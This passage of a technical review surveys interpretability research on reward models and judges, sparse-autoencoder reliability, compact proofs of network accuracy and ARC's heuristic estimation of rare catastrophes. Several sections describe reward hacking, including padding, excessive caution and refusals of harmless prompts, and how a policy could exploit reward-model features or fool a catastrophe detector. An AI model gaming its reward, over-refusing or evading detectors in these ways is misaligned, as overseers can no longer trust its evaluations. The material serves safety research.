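*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives three tests for whether a feature represents a concept. Switching it off should remove the concept from the model's behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour (sufficiency), and the intervention should affect nothing else (specificity).

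### Safety features and training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. For each feature they calculated

$$s_i = \frac{p_i - r_i}{p_i + r_i + C},$$

where $p_i$ and $r_i$ are its total activity in preferred and rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of $p_i+r_i$ over all features. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative $s_i$ for relevance to safety, and 32 received the top rating and went into the analysis.

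Shi and colleagues then used these features to find the comparisons that contributed most to safety, reversed some of their labels, and trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Labels reversed | 1B: safety, chat | 3B: safety, chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3%, 89.4% | 94.9%, 89.1% |
| 5%, at random | 92.8%, 84.1% | 93.9%, 84.6% |
| 5%, chosen by difference in reward | 77.7%, 57.5% | 81.1%, 54.5% |
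| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8%, 91.3% | 75.1%, 90.5% |

The features clearly pick out comparisons that matter for safety and little else. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised the two models' safety accuracy to 94.2% and 96.5%. These gains are less convincing, because reversing 0.5% of labels at random also raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points.

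The experiment changed the training data, not the features, so it doesn't show that a reward model calculates its scores from those features. The feature descriptions can also mislead. The feature with the largest $s_i$, 0.59, was more active in preferred responses, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. The feature may activate on any discussion of harm, including a refusal that mentions the danger.

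### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the reward model. Their design, SARM, cuts a Llama-3 model off at half its depth, passes the activations at the final token through a pretrained autoencoder's encoder, and scores the response as

$$\hat R = \sum_i w_i z_i .$$

The version based on the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model of the original size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 as a judge, so interpretability did not reduce accuracy here. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

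Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for safe responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. This is weaker evidence of specificity than it seems, because changing $w_i$ can't affect a response in which feature $i$ is inactive. The result mainly shows that, on this benchmark, the feature was active in safe responses to safety prompts and largely inactive in others.

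In SARM, the last step of the explanation, from features to score, is true by construction. But half a language model computes the feature activations, and people know what activates each feature only through examples. One feature with a positive weight is described as "ethical considerations", but the texts that activated it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If that sentence reliably activates the feature, a policy could raise its scores by adding it to every response.

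### Recovering a reward from a policy's behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the trained policy and don't need access to the reward model. If the trained policy $\pi$ is the best KL-penalized one and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, their probabilities determine the reward up to a prompt-only term:

$$\beta\hat R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + C(x).$$

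Suppose training made one response 20 times as likely and another twice as likely. Their values of $\beta\hat R$ then differ by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Beigi and colleagues estimate these differences from samples. They show a new network five responses to a prompt, one from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, and train it to identify the trained policy's response. The network gives each response a score $g$ and chooses response $i$ with probability

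$$\frac{e^{g(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{g(x,y_j)}}.$$

With enough data, the best possible $g$ equals $\beta\hat R$ up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

They tested this on policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two ordered 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. With GPT-4 as the judge, new policies trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, where 50% would be parity.

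A sparse autoencoder then splits the recovered reward into contributions from features. To find those responsible for reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues select features that raise the reward on a set of known hacked responses and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. They found 22 such features in a test of length bias, which covered unnecessary elaboration, repetition, caveats and padded lists. They found 19 in a test of excessive caution, including stock refusals and hedging.

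The total contribution of these features separated hacked from ordinary responses with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91. This is the probability that a random hacked response ranks above a random ordinary one, and it was between 0.68 and 0.72 for the proxy's own score. Further training with a penalty on the features gave these results, here alongside Miao and colleagues' InfoRM:

| Training | Target score | Proxy score minus target | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
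|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Penalty on hacking features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

These are large improvements, and refusals of harmful requests did not fall. But the method needs between 100 and 500 examples of the hacking it is supposed to find, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against kinds of hacking that nobody anticipated. They also note that several reward functions can produce the same policy. The method explains the recovered network, which learned only from responses that the two policies wrote. On responses that neither policy would write, this network could differ from the original reward model by any amount.

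### Audits of judges and reward models

Several other projects in 2026 looked for biases inside evaluators. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that an AI judge's scoring biases correspond to stable directions in its activations, and that intervening on these directions changes the bias. A linear predictor based on them identified the judge's failures on three held-out benchmarks with an AUC of 0.82. Because the benchmarks were new, this is useful evidence about the mechanism premise, but nobody had optimized the responses in them against the judge. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes a different fault, inconsistency between answer formats, to circuits (groups of connected components).

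*reward-lens* applied its tools to two widely used reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 comparisons each. *SteerRM* (2026) uses existing autoencoders to reduce biases in reward models without retraining them. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), earlier work with sparse features had not connected the attributes it found to edits that developers could reuse.

### Whether the features are real

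Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can find different features. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) cite overlaps as low as 30% for the standard design. They measure consistency by pairing each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the average absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible, and using that average as the score. TopK autoencoders scored about 0.80 on language-model activations, so the design matters a lot. But Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same, and that rare features vary most.

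A theorem that Song, Muhamed and colleagues adapt gives conditions under which the features are unique. Every activation must be an exact combination of at most $K$ features, no two such combinations may give the same activation, and the data must include a suitable set of

$$K\binom{M}{K}^2$$

activations, where $M$ is the number of features. For the autoencoders in *SAFER*, with $M = 16{,}384$ and $K = 64$, that is about $10^{363}$. These conditions are sufficient and may be much stricter than necessary, but the theorem can't guarantee that features of this kind are the right ones.

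An autoencoder also leaves out part of the computation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when one layer's activations were replaced with the best reconstructions then available, a language model predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A policy could exploit the part of a reward model's computation that the reconstruction misses.

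Features can look meaningful without reflecting anything the network learned. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods showed apparent social cognition in a dead salmon.

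Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this kind of problem and traced its source in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They collected 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards, and trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for them. The features that best distinguished the two groups separated them with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means perfectly separate groups and values near 0 mean overlapping ones. This separation alone doesn't show that the features represent good reasoning.

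Simpler explanations did nearly as well. A classifier that only counted words and phrases distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out data. Three properties of the text (its length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the final answer was boxed) gave 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the others. With all 16,384 features, the silhouette score was only 0.005, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all.

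Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly distinguished finished from unfinished solutions. Completeness may not fully explain the result, because removing the words associated with final answers hardly affected the word-counting classifier. The experiment was also small, with single runs. Even so, it gives strong reason not to name a feature after the contrast used to find it. *SAFER* selects features by a similar contrast, although the later ratings and the unchanged chat accuracy somewhat reduce the risk of mislabeling them.

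### Reading the neurons directly

In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the view that made autoencoders seem necessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons. Much of that evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Ordinary architectural improvements raised the interpretable share to between 99% and 100% without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

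Studies of language models support the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons have short descriptions that help predict when they are active.

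Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of a Gospel, and it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In Part 2 (2026), they report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

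Analyzing neurons instead of autoencoder features would avoid two of the problems with autoencoders. Neurons are part of the network, so they don't change when someone trains a new autoencoder, and using all of them involves no reconstruction error. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the network's running total, so its direct effect on a reward model's score is easy to calculate, apart from normalization. The evidence on neurons comes from image and language models, not reward models, but most reward models start out as language models.

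The number of neurons an explanation would need is less encouraging. In one model, Tigges and colleagues left part of the network untouched and, in the rest, switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neurons for each token. Prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if individual neurons are readable, an explanation of a score cannot be short if the score depends on a great many of them.

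*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that results like these depend on the texts researchers choose, and that a good explanation should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Tests of a reward model should also include text from a policy trained to raise its score.

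### Testing the mechanism premise

Interventions can refute a claimed mechanism. If a reward model penalizes dangerous advice through one feature, switching that feature off should raise the scores of dangerous responses. If the scores stay the same, that explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Passing such tests is weaker evidence. Suppose a reward model's score is the larger of two internal quantities, $a$ for accuracy and $b$ for confident tone. In every labelled response, $a$ lies between 1 and 3 and $b$ between 0 and 0.5. On these responses, setting $b$ to zero never changes the score and raising $a$ by 1 always adds a point, so both results support the description "the score measures accuracy". If a policy optimized against this score then learns to write so confidently that $b$ reaches 6, its responses will score 6 however inaccurate they are.

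A researcher could have discovered this by setting $b$ to 6 directly. Interventions can create internal states that no labelled text produces, which is an advantage over testing with more text. But someone has to choose which states to try, and 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. Some artificial states may also correspond to no possible text, in which case a strange score is harmless.

A feature's description can also fail on new inputs. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature has taken over part of its role. For example, a feature for words starting with S may be inactive on "short" if that word has its own feature. Likewise, a feature for dangerous advice might respond to every kind of danger in the labelled data but miss an unfamiliar one.

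Experiments can therefore refute the mechanism premise, but proving it would require a calculation that covers every input of interest, as the check of eight cases did for the adder. None of the reward-model studies above attempts such a calculation.

### Judging the tracking premise

Knowing how a reward model computes its score lets people predict some of its errors without new labels. Suppose inspection shows that the model adds a point for anything formatted as a reference, with a name, a year and a title. People can then predict that it will reward invented sources, even if no labelled response contains one. The strongest reason to study the mechanism is that people can judge one rule instead of millions of responses.

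It is harder to confirm that a rule is good. People might approve of a rule that rewards clear explanations and overlook that, on some unfamiliar topic, the clearest explanation is false. Labels on new responses can expose such a mistake, so the tracking premise can usually be refuted but not proved.

As with compliments, knowing exactly how much a feature adds to the score would not show whether it should add anything. The studies of reward models all bring in that judgement from outside. Beigi and colleagues need someone to identify hacked responses, and Shi and colleagues rely on GPT-4o to label what concerns safety.

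An adder can be checked against the definition of addition, and something similar may be possible for a reward model that only checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Nobody has written such a definition for helpfulness or good judgement, so even someone who fully understood a network that scores these qualities could not prove it correct.

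## Guarantees derived from a network's weights

Checking the adder's components and connections was enough to establish its output for every input. Trained networks have no components that simple, but an explanation of how a network works can still make most of the checking unnecessary. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) converted explanations of small transformers into proofs of lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

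### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and have to output the largest. Each has a single attention layer with one head (one set of queries, keys and values). There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare every proved bound with the true value. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

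In all of them, the head gives exponentially more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest of the four numbers gets 53% of the weight even if the other three are each only 1 smaller.

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once for each architecture, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and the proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

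The simplest program runs the network on every input. A much shorter one, the cubic proof, relies on attention computing a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers is never worse than the worst of them alone. For the input 7, 20, 50, 31, it checks sequences that combine 50 and 31 with either 7s or 20s, but not both. If the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original input. The number of checks therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

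Gross and colleagues also wrote 100 variants of a still shorter proof, bringing the total to 102 strategies. These variants use more of the explanation. For example, because a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, they treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the worst member. The table gives average results for some of the strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
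|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without splitting off averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the attention calculation simplified further | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee weakens quickly as operations are reduced further. When two terms in a sum depend on the same number, minimizing them separately gives a valid lower bound, but the bound can be too low, because the two minimums may occur at different values of that number. Moving the average of one term into the other before minimizing avoids most of this loss and doubles the guarantee, as the fourth row shows.

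### Errors that a proof has to assume

Shorter proofs give weaker bounds because every explanation leaves something out, and the bound must cover the worst case for whatever is missing. Suppose a score contains 10,000 unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are independent and average zero, their sum has a standard deviation of at most 1. If the proof cannot establish independence, its bound must cover sums as large as 100.

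Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a product of four matrices that determines the attention weights. A simple approximation of the whole product has a small error. When they approximated the factors separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Their networks had a single layer, so deeper ones should be harder.

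A false explanation of a network can weaken the bound but cannot invalidate the proof, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, require a program whose bound is valid whatever explanation it receives. Their networks combine two permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 inputs. Two earlier papers had given conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and neither led to a useful bound. The new explanation gave a proof about three times faster than running every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a network's mechanism. This is a stricter test than the interventions on features that interpretability researchers usually use.

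### Larger networks and AI provers

So far, someone had to write each proof by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe based on crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe many layers with one set of features. If layer $l$ has slope at most $K_l$, the error in the description satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

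where $\tau_l$ is the error that the layer adds. With $K_l = 2$ and $\tau_l = 0.1$ in every layer, a description that starts out perfect has an error bound of 102 after ten layers. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the recipe gave no useful bound on the whole model, although it did for single layers.

Other researchers have proved statements about every point in a small region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the whole model throughout such a region. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used similar tools on language models. They built a set containing the activations produced by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, then proved a limit on how much a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could differ from the real activations. In GPT-2, the discrepancy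 was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Retraining one autoencoder cut the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set for each layer. Their guarantees therefore apply to single layers, not to the model's response to a sentence.

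AI can now do some of the theorem proving. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how many attention heads a single layer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. The model derived most of the main theorems in about 9.5 hours without web access, and the proof checker Lean later verified all the results. One result is that parity, the function that determines whether the number of ones is odd, needs exactly $n$ heads. Each head contributes a ratio of two linear functions with a positive denominator, so multiplying the sum of $H$ heads by their denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most $H$ with the same sign as the sum. Parity changes $n$ times as the number of ones rises from 0 to $n$, so it requires a polynomial of degree at least $n$ and therefore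 at least $n$ heads.

These theorems hold for every setting of the weights, so they limit what an architecture can compute but do not show what a particular trained network computes. AI provers may well remove the need to write compact proofs by hand, but they would reduce the worst-case errors only if they also found structure that explains those errors.

### Estimating without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the obstacle is proving a lack of structure. People expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they know of no pattern that would favour any other share, and ARC wants to permit this kind of reasoning about networks. A heuristic explanation assumes that quantities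 are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. It would treat the 10,000 unexplained terms as independent, which gives an expected sum of around 1.

Such a conclusion can change when someone finds more structure. One of ARC's examples is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Someone who knows only that the last gate is an OR would estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE 75% of the time. Noticing that one half of the circuit computes the negation of the other half raises the estimate to 100%, and in this case the explanation is also a proof. For the networks that find the largest number, a heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

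ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows what this could achieve for rare events. Suppose a detector labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one random input in a million. If the structure of the model and detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}.$$

Estimating this probability by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. About three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, so the calculation estimates the probability of an event that nobody has observed.

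The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If a hidden common cause triggered all three once in a billion inputs, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that estimates based on structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context and $x$ is a random input. The matching sampling principle states that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$, at most proportional in length to the weights, that satisfy three conditions for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

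- $G$ takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
- Its error is no larger than that of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples:

$$\mathbb E_c\big[(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x M_\theta(c,x))^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

- $G$ is mechanistic.

The random context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but it roughly means that the estimator never assumes unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs examined, out of $2^n$. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$ until an explanation provided a reason to expect the same output on other inputs. This caution matters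 if a network might behave well only on the inputs people test.

The principle guarantees only that an explanation exists. ARC also proposes a stronger version, in which finding the explanation takes no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor.

### Random networks of width 256

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for a simple case, fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. They estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks numbers called cumulants, which describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are all zero. The method works as follows:

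1. Start with the cumulants of the input.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate how the multiplication changes the cumulants.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function and its powers with polynomials, and use these to calculate the new cumulants up to a chosen order $K$.
4. At the output, return the mean.

For instance, if $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. An output that adds two such neurons with weights 1 and −0.5 has a mean of about 0.20, which can be calculated without sampling. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related terms, so its input is nearly Gaussian and low-order cumulants describe it well.

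For a network of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, a speed-up by a factor of $n$. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and an $\varepsilon^2$ that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$.

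Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 agree with the theory for shallow networks. Cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because its code was not optimized.

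The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the probability that an internal value exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the error was less than 30% of that probability. Drawing 5,695 samples would miss such an event 99% of the time.

All of this relies on the weights being random. Training can create specific higher-order patterns that the method does not track, and extending it to trained networks is still an open problem. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the weights were no longer random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction.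 The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each training step, which ARC expects to be much more difficult.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the organization roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. As an example of how much work remains, *Returning to ARC* notes that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it solves randomly generated math problems, although anyone can find out by running the model.

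### When an optimizer chooses the inputs

A proof that one of the largest-number networks is right on every input would guarantee that no optimizer could find an input on which that network fails.

A proof about a stated distribution gives much less protection. The cubic proof guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy on uniformly random inputs, which leaves up to about 787,000 sequences on which the network could be wrong. An optimizer that finds one of them can use it every time. The cubic proof also identifies particular sequences on which the network is certainly right. If a developer accepted only those, the proof would cover every accepted input.

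A proof about a distribution can still be useful if optimization is limited. If optimization makes no response more than $r$ times as likely as it was under the starting policy, the probability of failure rises by at most a factor of $r$. For the best KL-penalized policy, with proxy scores between 0 and 1, $r$ is at most $e^\beta$. If the starting policy has a proved failure rate of one in a million, the failure rate after optimization is at most 2.2% at $\beta = 10$, but the bound exceeds 100% at $\beta = 14$.

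A heuristic estimate can be wrong even for the distribution it describes, and an optimizer can break its assumptions. If a policy earns reward when three conditions hold together, it will learn to produce them together, even if they were independent before. The estimate would then need to be recalculated for the new distribution. ARC plans to do this during training, by searching for inputs that make a catastrophe as likely as possible while adjusting the model to make it as unlikely as possible. But this makes the estimate a proxy too, and training could lower it by exploiting its errors, so ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls for an estimator that is robust to adversarial pressure. It also warns that cryptographic methods could in principle hide a network's structure from anyone who sees only the finished weights, which is one reason ARC wants to follow the training process.

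### The need for a formal target

Gross and colleagues' approach applies to any measure of performance that has a formal specification. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, the specification takes one line. A comparable theorem for a reward model might state that $|\hat R(z)-R^*(z)| \le 0.1$ for every response $z$ up to a certain length. To prove it, someone would first have to write $R^*$ as a formula or a program.

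Proof checking has such a definition. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a language model using Lean to check its proofs. If Lean's small core program is correct, Lean will never accept a proof of a false theorem, however much the model is optimized. This guarantee would not cover a reward for each valid step, since Lean also accepts valid steps that bring the proof no closer to completion.

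Even in mathematics, the formal target may differ from what people want. *AIProver* (2026) lists four requirements for translating written mathematics into Lean, and Lean can check only two of them. A judge has to assess whether the translation is faithful. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave a chatbot a true statement with a faulty proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used a different argument. This proves the theorem, but it is a failure if the goal was to find out whether the original argument works.

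No formal definition of human approval exists. ARC's plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, however slow it is to compute. ARC acknowledges that it has recently given this problem very little thought. One candidate is the user's own later judgement, but the definition would have to distinguish between improving the world and persuading the user that it has improved.

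A developer could use a second network as the target, as Wolf and colleagues did in their simulation. A theorem could then bound the difference between the two networks on every response, but not the difference between the second network and people. ARC's catastrophe detector has the same weakness, because a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it.

Narrower claims about a reward model don't require a complete definition of quality. For example, one could claim that adding a stock compliment never raises the score of any response up to a given length. This is provable in principle because it concerns only the proxy. But a proof would have to track a very large set of texts through the whole network, which verifiers cannot yet do even for small language models.
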